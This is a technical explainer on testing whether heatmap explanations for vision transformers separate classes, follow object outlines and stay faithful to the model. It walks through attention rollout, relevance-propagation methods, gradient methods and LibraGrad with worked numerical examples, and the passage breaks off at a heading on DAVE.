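# Evaluating class-specific and boundary-precise explanations for vision transformers

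## Vision transformers, heatmaps and the two properties under test

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. The design comes from machine translation. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied it to images almost unchanged in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* and found that, with enough training images, it could match or beat the best convolutional networks. Those are an older kind of image model that builds its output from small neighbouring regions.

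People who use such a classifier often want to know which parts of a picture led to its answer. The usual tool is an attribution map, or heatmap, a coloured overlay that scores each pixel or patch by its contribution to a chosen output. An evaluator can test whether the map changes correctly for a different class and whether it follows the outline of the object.

A photograph of a cat and a dog can illustrate both questions. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) used one to present its heatmap method for convolutional networks. Its class names for the two animals, "tiger cat" and "boxer", come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

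### From pixels to class scores

Suppose the photograph measures 224 by 224 pixels and the model is ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, a common choice in heatmap studies. Since $224 / 16 = 14$, the patches form a grid of 14 rows and 14 columns, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The model multiplies these by a learned matrix to get a vector of 768 numbers, the patch token. (The two numbers match only by coincidence; ViT-Large turns the same patch into 1,024 numbers.) The model adds a learned position vector to each token to record where in the picture the patch came from. It also puts a class token at the front, which starts out the same for every image, bringing the total to 197 tokens.

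These pass through 12 layers, and each layer begins with attention, a weighted exchange of information between tokens. From every token the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares token *i*'s query with the keys of all 197 tokens, turns the results into positive weights that sum to one, and gives token *i* the average of the values under those weights. In matrix form,

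$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad O = AV,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values, and $d_h$ is their length. $A$ is a table of 197 by 197 weights. Its class-token row lists how much the class token takes from each patch. ViT-Base runs 12 such exchanges side by side in every layer (each one is a "head", with vectors of 64 numbers), so a single photograph produces 144 of these tables. The layer adds the outcome to each token's old vector, then sends every token separately through a small two-layer network and adds that result too.

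A patch can exchange information with any other patch, not only its neighbours. A patch over the cat's ear can draw on the dog's muzzle in the very first layer, and tokens accumulate more context with every layer, as Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. By the last layer, the "ear" token holds information about much more than the ear. Assigning a late token's score to its original 256 pixels in a heatmap therefore assumes that the token still mainly describes those pixels.

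After the last layer, a classifier reads only the class token, not the final patch tokens, and returns one raw score, or logit, for each class (1,000 for a model trained on ImageNet). A patch can therefore affect the logits only through what the class token has collected from it in the transformer's layers, directly or through other patches. Many newer transformers work differently. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested models from five later families and found that none had a class token. Some of them also replace all-to-all attention with windowed or linear attention.

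### The claim behind a heatmap

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, defines a feature attribution as a list of numbers that distributes credit for one prediction among the input's features. For a classifier, that prediction is the score of one class. A heatmap therefore depends on the model, the image and a target class, which need not be the class the model predicted. If ViT-Base predicts "boxer", we can still compute a heatmap for its "tiger cat" score.

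The score is normally the logit, which matters because probabilities must sum to one across classes. Painting over the dog can therefore raise the probability of "tiger cat" without changing its logit. A map of the probability would mix evidence for the cat with evidence against the dog.

Many ViT methods produce one score per patch. Chefer and colleagues arrange the 196 scores in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarge it to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values. *DAVE* (2026), a more recent heatmap method, does the same for the patch-level methods in its comparisons. The enlarged map looks continuous, but it contains no more information than the 196 scores. A cat 100 pixels wide spans about six patches, so the edge of the cat in the map can easily lie several pixels from its edge in the photograph.

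Someone who publishes such a map claims, roughly, that the bright regions contributed more to this class score than the dark ones. However, Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from causal effect, which is how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. They argue that most attribution methods do not measure causal effect without further assumptions. Every method also depends on choices such as what counts as the "absence" of a feature, and two methods that make different choices can produce different maps of the same prediction.

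### Class separation and boundary precision

Selvaraju and colleagues said a good visual explanation should be "class-discriminative", localizing the target category in the image, and "high-resolution", capturing fine detail. The two properties tested here, class specificity and boundary precision, are similar.

Class separation means that maps for different target classes in one image each highlight the evidence for their own class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "tiger cat" map should highlight whatever raised the tiger cat logit, perhaps the stripes and pointed ears, and the "boxer" map should highlight whatever raised the boxer logit. A difference between the maps is not enough to show class separation, because one map could be noisier or the method could have swapped the animals. Some overlap can also be correct. If the carpet raises both logits, it belongs in both maps.

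Boundary precision is how closely the highlighted area follows the object's outline. The ideal "tiger cat" map would cover the whole cat and nothing else. High resolution helps but doesn't guarantee this, since a map can pick out individual whiskers and still place half its highlights on the background. Chefer and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a heatmap should highlight all of the object's pixels or only the sparse locations that led to the decision. Maps of the whole object are more useful for segmentation, and they tend to please human viewers.

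An explanation can be class-specific without being boundary-precise, and vice versa. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied their method, Grad-CAM, to an image of a cat and a dog, it highlighted a blob on the cat for "tiger cat" and a blob on the dog for "boxer". The maps separated the classes well, but they came from a grid of about 14 by 14 cells, which was too coarse to trace a paw. Guided Backpropagation, an older method in the same comparison, showed fine detail in both animals but produced nearly identical pictures for the two classes.

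A method that always traces the most prominent animal, whichever class it is asked to explain, would earn an excellent score for boundary precision on photographs of single cats. A test would need a second object, or at least a second target class, to reveal that the method ignores the class it is given.

### Faithfulness

A heatmap can separate classes and trace boundaries perfectly and still fail as an explanation. Suppose a program ignores the classifier, finds the animals with a separate segmentation model, and highlights whichever one the user names. Its "tiger cat" map would cover the cat exactly and its "boxer" map would cover the dog exactly, but neither would contain any information about how the classifier reached its scores.

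The two properties under test do not include faithfulness, which is how well the map reflects what the model's output depends on, whether or not that is the object. If a model recognises dogs partly by the grass they tend to stand on, a faithful "boxer" map has to include the grass. If it recognises a cat by one ear, and the ear covers two of the cat's 40 patches, a faithful map highlights only those two patches and scores badly against the cat's outline. Maps that separate two classes poorly can also be faithful, if the model uses the same evidence for both.

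Selvaraju and colleagues found a case of this kind in a convolutional network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search engine. It reached only 82% accuracy on a new test set, and its heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, a retrained model reached 90%. The retraining is better evidence than the heatmaps because performance improved when the suspected cue, gender, became less useful. Scoring those heatmaps against outlines of whole people would have penalized them for concentrating on faces and hairstyles, which is what revealed the problem.

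Conversely, a heatmap that matches the object well does not prove that the model relied on that object. *ImageNet*-style localization scores make this mistake easy. *Where Not to Learn* (2026), which trains classifiers to use annotated regions, warns that such a pointing score does not by itself establish causal reliance.

The deletion test checks a heatmap against the model's output. An evaluator removes regions of the image, from the highest score on the map to the lowest, and records how the class score or the accuracy falls. A steep early fall suggests that the map highlighted regions the prediction depended on. One weakness of the test is that an image with regions removed is unlike anything in the training data.

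### Boxes, masks and image sets

Measuring how well a heatmap matches an object requires a record of where the object is. A bounding box is the smallest upright rectangle that encloses the object. A pixel mask marks each pixel as inside or outside it. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, made masks for their image set partly because boxes limit how accurately anyone can score a detector. The same limit applies to heatmaps, because a box can include a lot of background, such as the wall behind a cat with a raised tail.

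On Nishankar and colleagues' 1,000 test images, the boxes covered 59% of the picture on average and the masks 18%. An oval fills about 79% of its box, so objects that fill less than a third of theirs are probably thin, ragged or in several pieces (one box around two distant birds includes the sky between them). With boxes this large, a randomly chosen point lands inside more than half the time. On three of their models, Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the box on nearly every image, but only 51% to 60% of the map's total weight fell inside the mask. Box size does not explain all of that gap, because the second measure also uses the whole map instead of a single point.

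Masks cost more to annotate than boxes, which is why ImageNet, the largest image set, originally lacked them. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes boxes as the only object locations in ImageNet. Gao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation*, later added masks to part of it, as ImageNet-S. Their annotators enlarged small images to 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and placed some 400 to 500 points along the contours in each. Errors in these outlines are likely to be small compared with a 16-pixel patch.

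| Image set | Categories | What the annotators marked | Size | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | One label per image; in validation images, a box around every instance of that label | 50,000 validation images | Russakovsky and colleagues; Chefer and colleagues |
| ImageNet-Segmentation | 445 | Masks that divide object from background | 4,276 images | Chefer and colleagues |
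| ImageNet-S | 919 | Masks for all objects in its categories, in validation and test images | 12,419 validation and 27,423 test images | Gao and colleagues |
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 20 | Boxes, with masks on a subset | 1,464 training and 1,449 validation images in the mask subset | Gao and colleagues; Lin and colleagues |
| COCO | 91 | A separate mask for each object | 2.5 million objects in 328,000 images | Lin and colleagues |

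The dataset determines which property one can test. In ImageNet, the cat-and-dog photograph would have a single label. If that label were "tiger cat", only the cat would have a box, so nobody could score the "boxer" map. ImageNet-S is better suited to this test, but only 1,125 of its 12,419 validation images (about 9%) contain two or more of its categories. COCO has an average of 7.7 labelled objects per image, compared with 2.3 in PASCAL VOC.

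COCO and PASCAL VOC, however, label the second animal only as "dog". ImageNet's organisers chose 1,000 categories such that none contains another, so a model with a "boxer" logit has no "dog" logit to explain. The evaluator has to retrain the classifier on the new labels or decide which breeds count as "dog", and either choice affects the maps.

### The order of work

The evaluator first chooses a heatmap method that works with the model, since some methods need a class token or an attention table that newer designs lack. Class separation is the natural first test because one more map of the same photograph, with "boxer" as the target class instead of "tiger cat", is enough to expose a method that ignores the target class. Outline match comes next and needs masks. The evaluator then checks, by deletion and other means, whether the highlighted regions matter to the model's score. Tests with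 users come last, once there is a map worth showing them, and measure whether people can do anything better with the heatmap than without it.

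## Heatmaps from attention and relevance propagation

ViT-Base produces 144 attention matrices for every image, and the earliest transformer heatmaps use only these matrices. Later methods start from the class score and work backwards through the network, dividing the score among the tokens in each layer. A method can distinguish between classes only if its calculation depends on the target class, so this is the first thing to check in each method.

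To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the photograph has only two patches, one showing the cat and one showing the dog. With the class token, that makes three tokens. Each list of three numbers below is in the order class token, cat patch, dog patch.

### Attention rollout

The simplest heatmap is the class token's row in the last layer's attention table. By that layer, however, the tokens have mixed, so attention to the cat token also picks up information from other parts of the image. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout to address this problem in language models. Rollout multiplies the attention tables of all the layers together to trace each token back to the input.

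Rollout begins by averaging each layer's table over its heads. Suppose the class token's averaged row is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Each layer also adds the token's old vector to the result of attention, and rollout approximates this by treating the new token as half old token and half attention. The class token's old vector corresponds to the row (1, 0, 0), so the mixed row is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2,\ 0.6,\ 0.2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1,\ 0,\ 0) = (0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.1).$$

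Doing this for every token and every layer gives the general formula

$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}, \qquad R_0 = I,$$

where $A_L$ is the averaged table of layer $L$ and $I$ is the identity matrix.

Now add a second layer in which the class token's mixed row is again (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Suppose that in the first layer the mixed rows were (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) for the cat token and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) for the dog token. The class token's row after both layers is

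$$0.6\,(0.6, 0.3, 0.1) + 0.3\,(0.1, 0.7, 0.2) + 0.1\,(0.1, 0.1, 0.8) = (0.4,\ 0.4,\ 0.2).$$

The dog patch's 0.2 consists of 0.06 that the class token had already collected in the first layer, 0.06 that came through the cat token, and 0.08 that came from the dog token itself. Rollout then drops the class token's own entry and arranges the rest as a heatmap, which can't show detail finer than the patches.

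The rollout calculation doesn't use a class index, so it produces identical maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer", with the cat patch twice as bright as the dog patch in both. This shows, without an experiment, that rollout fails to separate classes.

Rollout also leaves out the value vectors, the small networks that follow attention, and the classifier. Chefer and colleagues point out that it does not separate positive from negative contributions. A patch that strongly lowers the "tiger cat" score can appear bright in the heatmap because the class token attended to it.

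The original evidence for rollout came from text. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, then blanked out one word at a time and recorded how the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, rollout had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with these changes, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. On a sentiment classifier, they compared both methods with input gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. The verb task had two possible answers, so evidence for one was also evidence against the other, and a map that was not class-specific could still score well. Abnar and Zuidema urged caution because the method makes "many simplifying assumptions".

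Rollout needs a class token and an attention matrix covering every pair of tokens, so Nishankar and colleagues could apply it to only one of the seven transformers in their benchmark, the original ViT.

### Relevance propagation and conservation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins at the other end of the model, with the score of the target class. It divides that score among the numbers that produced it, then divides each share among the numbers one layer further back, and continues until it reaches the image. A number's share is its relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the principle behind this as conservation: in each layer, the contributions add up to the logit. In symbols,

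$$\sum_j R_j^{(\ell)} = f_c(x) \quad \text{for every layer } \ell,$$

where $f_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$ for image $x$.

For example, a neuron with inputs 1, 2 and 1 and weights 2, 1 and −1 receives contributions of 2, 2 and −1, which add up to an output of 3. If this output has a relevance of 3, the basic rule of LRP (the "ε-rule", named after a tiny number that prevents division by zero) assigns 2, 2 and −1 to the inputs. A common variant, the "$z^+$-rule", counts only positive contributions and assigns 1.5, 1.5 and 0.

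Conservation means that the relevance values in a heatmap sum to the logit, so they are in the same units as the logit. If the "tiger cat" logit is 8 and the cat's patches have a total relevance of 6, the method attributes three-quarters of the score to them. A rollout value of 0.4 can't be read this way. Conservation is also easy to check by adding up the map and comparing the sum with the logit.

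Conservation does not determine how to divide the score, though. Both rules above conserve the relevance of 3, but so would a useless rule that gave every input 1. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) therefore also requires the division to approximate the behaviour of the layer's function as closely as possible.

Conservation also does not guarantee class separation. Suppose a method explains a "tiger cat" logit of 8 by assigning 6 to the cat patch and 2 to the dog patch, and a "boxer" logit of 4 by assigning 3 and 1 to the same patches. Each map sums to its logit, so both satisfy conservation, but they look the same after the usual rescaling for display.

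A relevance of 6 also doesn't mean that deleting the cat patch would lower the logit by 6. The drop could be 2 or 10, because the other tokens would exchange different information without that patch.

Patch tokens include a position vector, so part of the score may depend on where a patch was rather than what it showed. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found that existing LRP methods for transformers ignored this position information and therefore violated conservation.

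### Chefer's method: relevance times gradient

Chefer and colleagues combined layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with attention rollout. Many later methods borrow from theirs or compete with it.

The method first runs LRP from the target class back to every attention table, giving each attention weight a relevance. Two operations in a transformer make this difficult. When a layer adds two vectors, large numbers of opposite sign can nearly cancel. For example, 1,001 and −1,000 add up to 1, so a relevance of 1 is split into relevances of 1,001 and −1,000, which have the right total but are useless individually. When attention multiplies two sets of activations, the standard rule assigns the full relevance of the result to each factor, which doubles the total. In both cases, the method rescales the relevances to restore the total and keep the individual values within bounds.

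The method then computes the gradient of the class logit with respect to each attention weight, which is how fast the logit would rise if that weight rose slightly. It multiplies gradient by relevance, sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads and adds the identity:

$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\left[\left(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\right)^{+}\right].$$

Here $b$ is the layer, $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the average over heads, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $^+$ sets negative values to zero. The last step multiplies these tables across layers, as in rollout, and takes the class token's row. The map again has one score per patch.

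In the two-patch case, suppose the relevances in the class token's row are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for both classes, so that only the gradients differ. More attention to the cat patch raises the "tiger cat" logit and lowers the "boxer" logit, and the dog patch does the reverse:

| Target class | Gradient | Gradient × relevance | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tiger cat" | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 0.6, −0.2) | (0, 0.6, 0) |
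| "boxer" | (0, −1, 1) | (0, −0.6, 0.2) | (0, 0, 0.2) |

The "tiger cat" map highlights only the cat, and the "boxer" map highlights only the dog. Rollout would have produced the same map for both classes because the attention is the same for both.

The gradients don't always have opposite signs. Suppose attention to either animal raises the "boxer" logit, but attention to the dog patch raises it twice as much, with gradients of (0, 0.5, 1). The products are now (0, 0.3, 0.2), and the cat is the brightest part of the "boxer" map because its larger relevance outweighs its smaller gradient. The map can therefore highlight the wrong animal even though the gradients are computed for the "boxer" class.

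In a real model, the target class enters twice, once at the start of LRP and once through the gradient. Chefer and colleagues' comparisons suggest that LRP alone does little to separate the classes. They tested standard LRP and a partial version from *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), a study of language models that propagated relevance only as far as the attention heads. On photographs with two objects, both versions gave nearly the same map for each class. Grad-CAM was the only older method they tried that produced different maps, and they found those unconvincing. This evidence consists of example pictures judged by eye, though the results of a deletion test on predicted and true classes are consistent with it.

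The similarity has a plausible mathematical explanation. The LRP rule in that comparison passes on only positive contributions, so each layer redistributes relevance using non-negative shares that are the same for every class. The class affects only the starting relevance, and repeated redistribution of this kind tends to erase differences in that starting relevance.

The LRP stage conserves total relevance, but multiplying by the gradient, removing negative values and adding the identity all change that total, so the scores in the final map are not shares of the logit. Achtibat and colleagues describe the map as an approximation of the mean squared relevance, and object that the method cannot show evidence against a class. They also report that Chefer and colleagues later dropped the LRP stage and multiplied the gradient by the attention weights instead, which improved faithfulness in the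 models they tested.

### AttnLRP: rules for the softmax and for products

AttnLRP is designed to make LRP work through the whole transformer, without rollout or a separate gradient. The basic LRP rule covers the weighted sums that make up most of a transformer. An activation function with one input and one output passes its relevance on. Attention is harder because it multiplies activations by one another and applies a softmax, which turns comparison scores into positive weights that sum to one.

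Consider one number in the class token's attention output. Suppose the attention weights are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and the tokens' values are (0, 2, −1). The contributions are 0, 1.2 and −0.2, and they add up to 1. Let this output have a relevance of 1. AttnLRP divides it in proportion to the contributions, then splits each contribution equally between the attention weight and the value that produced it. The cat's attention weight and value receive 0.6 each, and the dog's receive −0.1 each. The total is still 1. For a whole table the rule is

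$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p A_{ji} V_{ip}\, \frac{R(O_{jp})}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon},$$

where $j$ is the token that attends, $i$ the token it attends to, and $p$ runs over the numbers in the output vector. The 2 in the denominator does the halving.

The relevance of the attention weights then has to pass through the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues approximate the softmax by a straight line around its actual input and obtain

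$$R(x_i) = x_i\left(R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j)\right),$$

where $x_i$ is a comparison score and $s_i$ the attention weight it becomes. Scores of (0, 1.10, 0) produce the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The weights' relevances, from the step above, are (0, 0.6, −0.1), which add up to 0.5. The cat's score therefore receives 1.10 × (0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.33, and the other two receive nothing because they are zero.

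Achtibat and colleagues assign the remaining 0.17 to a hidden constant, or bias, instead of to any input. They argue that a softmax with only zeros as input still gives every token an equal weight, so part of its output does not come from its input. Other versions of LRP enforce strict conservation by distributing the full amount among the inputs. When Achtibat and colleagues tried this on a language model, relevances that had been between −4 and 4 grew to around $10^{15}$, and the heatmaps looked like random noise.

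LayerNorm, which rescales each token to a standard size, creates the opposite problem. Doubling every number in a token leaves LayerNorm's output almost unchanged, so the same straight-line approximation would assign nearly all the relevance to the bias. AttnLRP avoids this by passing relevance straight through the rescaling. Ali, Schnake and colleagues had already identified attention heads and LayerNorm as the main reasons gradients give unreliable explanations of transformers in *XAI for Transformers*. They treated both the attention weights and the rescaling factor as constants.

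AttnLRP starts from the target class's logit and propagates relevance backward as positive or negative values. A dog patch can therefore count as evidence against "tiger cat", which is not possible in Chefer's method. AttnLRP also propagates relevance past the patch tokens to the 768 colour values in each patch, so its map can have a score for every pixel.

Propagating relevance to individual pixels makes finer detail possible, but that detail doesn't mean that the model found the object's outline. Within a patch, the basic rule gives each colour value a share of the patch's relevance proportional to the value times its learned weight. A sharp change of colour can therefore appear as an edge in the heatmap even if the later layers treated the patch as a single unit.

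Heatmaps of deep ViTs also tend to be noisy. AttnLRP reduces the noise with the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the neuron's output. For the neuron from earlier, with γ = 0.25, the contributions become 2.5, 2.5 and −1, and the relevances become 1.875, 1.875 and −0.75. These relevances also add up to 3, and they fall between the results of the ε-rule and the $z^+$-rule.

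The γ-rule improved faithfulness more than the softmax rule did. Achtibat and colleagues measured faithfulness on ViT-B/16 as the gap between two deletion curves, one for removing the least relevant regions first and one for removing the most relevant first. Ali and colleagues' method scored 2.53 with the ε-rule and 6.06 with the γ-rule. AttnLRP, which adds the softmax rule, scored 6.19. An evaluator comparing two LRP methods should therefore check that they use the same γ, which Achtibat and colleagues say has to be tuned to the model and dataset.

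*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that splitting relevance equally between the factors of a product violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. For example, two networks can compute the same product of three activations $a$, $b$ and $c$ in different ways. If a network multiplies all three in one step, each receives a third of the relevance. If it multiplies $a$ by $b$ first and then multiplies the result by $c$, $c$ receives half of the relevance, and $a$ and $b$ receive a quarter each.

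### HiLRP: one set of rules for newer transformers

AttnLRP has no specific rules for the attention in many newer transformers, and Nishankar and colleagues reported it only for the original ViT in their August 2026 benchmark. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, proposed a way to cover the other designs. They argue that these models mostly arrange the same few operations differently, so a rule for each type of operation is enough:

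| Type of operation | Examples | What HiLRP does |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Query, key and value projections; merging of patches | Divides relevance in proportion to contributions |
| Product of two activations | Queries times keys; attention weights times values | Holds one factor fixed and sends all relevance through the other |
| Normalization or gating | Softmax; LayerNorm | Holds the divisor or gate fixed |
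| Reindexing | Cutting the image into windows; shifting or joining tokens | Moves each relevance along with its number |

If each step conserves relevance, a chain of steps does too. To cover a new model, someone has to label each of its modules with one of the four types. A model with a different kind of operation needs another rule, as with state-space models, which mix tokens through a recurrence.

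Swin, a widely used newer transformer, computes attention inside small windows and reduces the number of tokens between stages by patch merging. Each merge joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches, in a 2 by 2 block, and multiplies them by a learned matrix to make one new token. By the last stage the grid is only 7 by 7, and each cell stands for 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-pixel image. A heatmap from that stage alone would be coarser than one from ViT-Base.

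HiLRP reverses the merging. Let $c_{po}$ be what the joined input $a_p$ contributes to the number $y_o$ in the new token, counted as zero if the weight between them is negative. Each input then receives relevance in proportion to its contributions:

$$R(a_p) = \sum_o \frac{c_{po}}{\varepsilon + \sum_q c_{qo}}\, R(y_o).$$

Because $p$ identifies both the patch and the position in its vector, each share of relevance returns to the patch it came from. For example, if a merged token has a relevance of 4 and the positive contributions of its four patches are 3, 1, 0 and 0, the patches receive 3, 1, 0 and 0. Enlarging the coarse map without using these contributions could instead give each patch 1. Repeating this redistribution at every merge recovers the finer grid. The released method uses the γ-rule, with γ = 0.25, instead of this positive-only formula.

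Like Ali and colleagues, and unlike AttnLRP, HiLRP holds the attention weights fixed and sends all relevance through the values. In the earlier example, the cat's value receives the full 1.2, the dog's receives −0.2, and the comparison scores receive none. Nishankar and colleagues chose this because the softmax rule kept only 0.29 of the relevance in their test, compared with 0.82 for fixed weights. On ViT-B, the softmax rule localized objects better but more than doubled the conservation error.

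With fixed attention weights, the heatmap cannot show why the class token attended to the cat. The "tiger cat" and "boxer" maps of the photograph also route relevance through the same attention weights, so they can differ only through the contents of the tokens and the later layers. Achtibat and colleagues object that fixed weights reduce faithfulness and leave queries and keys unexplained. For standard ViTs, however, they found little difference between the two approaches, and they recommend fixed weights where speed matters.

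Like AttnLRP, HiLRP starts from the target class's logit and can return a score for every pixel. It takes one forward and one backward pass, which also produce a separate map for each stage of the model. HiLRP conserves relevance exactly for tokens in the operations covered by the proof, but only approximately for pixels, partly because of the γ-rule. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that localization depends on γ in every model they tested, and that their theory does not determine the value of γ.

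### LeGrad and TokenTM

LeGrad and TokenTM again use attention tables and gradients, without LRP. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) uses the gradient itself as the heatmap. At each layer, it averages the tokens, applies the classifier to that average to score the target class, and computes the gradient of this score with respect to the layer's attention table. It then removes negative values, averages over the heads and the tokens that attend, and averages the maps from all layers without multiplying across layers.

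This changes the result in the earlier "boxer" case, where the gradients were (0, 0.5, 1). Chefer's method multiplied them by relevance and highlighted the cat. LeGrad would use the gradients alone and highlight the dog. LeGrad has the opposite weakness, because it can highlight a patch that received almost no attention if more attention to it would raise the score.

LeGrad scores the target class at every layer, using that layer's averaged tokens. The model's own classifier reads the class token after the last layer, so LeGrad's early maps explain scores that the model does not compute when it classifies an image. On ViT-B/16, LeGrad processed 96 images a second, compared with 4 for LRP. It also adapts easily, and has a version for models that replace the class token with a final attention step. Its maps have one score per patch.

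*Token Transformation Matters* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different gap in attention-based methods. An attention weight shows how much of a token the model takes, but not how the layer changes the token first. Suppose the class token gives the cat patch a weight of 0.6 and the dog patch 0.2. If the layer shrinks the cat's vector from length 1 to 0.5 and stretches the dog's from 1 to 3, the weighted lengths are 0.3 and 0.6, so the dog patch contributes more.

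The paper's method, TokenTM, multiplies each attention weight by this change in length and by a softmax over cosine similarities, which is larger when the token keeps its direction. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the largest softmax factor in a layer is at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the smallest, while the change in length has no such limit. TokenTM makes a similar adjustment for the small networks between attention steps, which rollout omits. It then multiplies the tables across layers, again producing one score per patch.

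TokenTM makes its maps class-specific by using a gradient with negative values removed, as in Chefer's method, but Wu and colleagues define it as the gradient of the class probability, not the logit. A TokenTM map for "tiger cat" can therefore include patches that raise that class's probability only by lowering the "boxer" logit.

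## Heatmaps from gradients, feature maps, patch scores and masked inputs

Attention and relevance methods depend on rules written for the parts of a transformer. Simpler methods need only the gradient of the class score, the output of one layer, or a rerun of the model on an altered image. Researchers developed most of these simpler methods for convolutional networks, and several behave differently on a ViT.

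### Input gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad

One backward pass gives the gradient of a class logit, $\partial f_c/\partial x_p$, for all 150,528 pixel values $x_p$ in a 224 × 224 colour image. The gradient measures how sensitive the logit is to a pixel value, not how much that value contributes to it, so a common variant multiplies the gradient by the pixel value. In a linear model, these "input × gradient" products are the exact contributions to the logit.

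A transformer is not linear, and its score can level off. Take a logit that rises with a feature until the feature reaches 1 and then stays at 1. If the feature is at 2, the gradient is zero, and input × gradient assigns it nothing although it produced the whole score. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, often plain black, to the real one:

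$$\mathrm{IG}_p(x) = (x_p - \bar{x}_p)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(\bar{x} + a(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_p}\, da.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the feature receives 2 × 0.5 = 1, as it should. With the exact integral, the attributions add up to the difference between the logits of the image and the baseline. But the baseline also affects what can appear in the map. With a black baseline, $x_p - \bar{x}_p$ is zero for every black pixel, so a black cat gets no attribution however much the model relied on it.

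Software approximates the integral in integrated gradients with a finite sum, which is inaccurate on transformers. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) tested the method with 50 steps on seven large classifiers. On average, the attributions differed by 6.2 from the total they should add up to, not much better than the 8.3 for plain input × gradient. The paper also proves that no approximation with a fixed number of steps can rule out this instability.

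SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the picture with different random noise $\epsilon_k$:

$$\mathrm{SG}_p(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f_c(x+\epsilon_k)}{\partial x_p}.$$

SmoothGrad removes speckle that changes from one noisy copy of the picture to the next. On a ViT, though, much of the noise has a fixed pattern. The model turns the colour values of every patch into a token with the same matrix $E$, so the gradient for the pixels of patch $i$ is $E^{\top}g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient that reaches its token. Every 16 by 16 tile of the map is therefore a mixture of the same 768 small patterns, and if a few of them dominate, they repeat across the map. The map can also jump at patch borders, because neighbouring pixels on either side belong to different tokens. Attention sharpens these borders, because the model may use a lot from one patch and little from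 the next, so the size of $g_i$ changes abruptly between them. Adding noise to the picture doesn't move the patch grid, so the grid is in the same place in every copy and averaging doesn't remove it.

### LibraGrad: repairing the backward pass

Mehri and colleagues trace a different fault to multiplication and division, which a transformer uses far more than a classical convolutional network. For the product of 2 and 3, the gradients are 3 and 2, so input × gradient gives 6 to each factor, a total of 12 for an output of 6. Dividing 6 by 3 produces the opposite error, because the numerator receives 2 and the denominator −2, a total of zero for an output of 2. LayerNorm divides each token by its own standard deviation, so almost all the attribution that passes through it can cancel in this way.

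LibraGrad changes only the backward pass, so the model's predictions stay the same. Like Ali and colleagues, it treats the attention weights and the divisor in LayerNorm as constants, and it also does this for the gates in activation functions. Where two branches of equal standing are multiplied together, it halves the gradient of each. In the division above, treating the denominator as a constant leaves 2 for the numerator, which is the right total. When Mehri and colleagues also counted the contributions of bias terms, the average gap between attributions and logit fell from 11.0 to 0.0.

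The LayerNorm repair mattered most. On one model, the full method had a deletion score of 71.7, where higher is better. Removing the LayerNorm repair lowered the score to 49.9, but removing the attention repair as well brought it back up to 61.2. Repairing only the attention was therefore worse than repairing neither, because the two faults had partly offset each other. The gates in the activation functions made almost no difference.

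Mehri and colleagues' results include exceptions to the improvement they describe as universal. On the largest DeiT III model, a later ViT variant, the repair lowered a Grad-CAM variant's score for matching object masks from 60.3 to 46.7. A correct total also doesn't guarantee a useful pixel map. On ViT-B, the repair raised the deletion score of input × gradient only from 34.4 to 38.6, compared with 26.5 for a random order. The score for a version that adds up the maps from every layer rose from 44.2 to 63.1.

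### DAVE: splitting the derivative, then averaging

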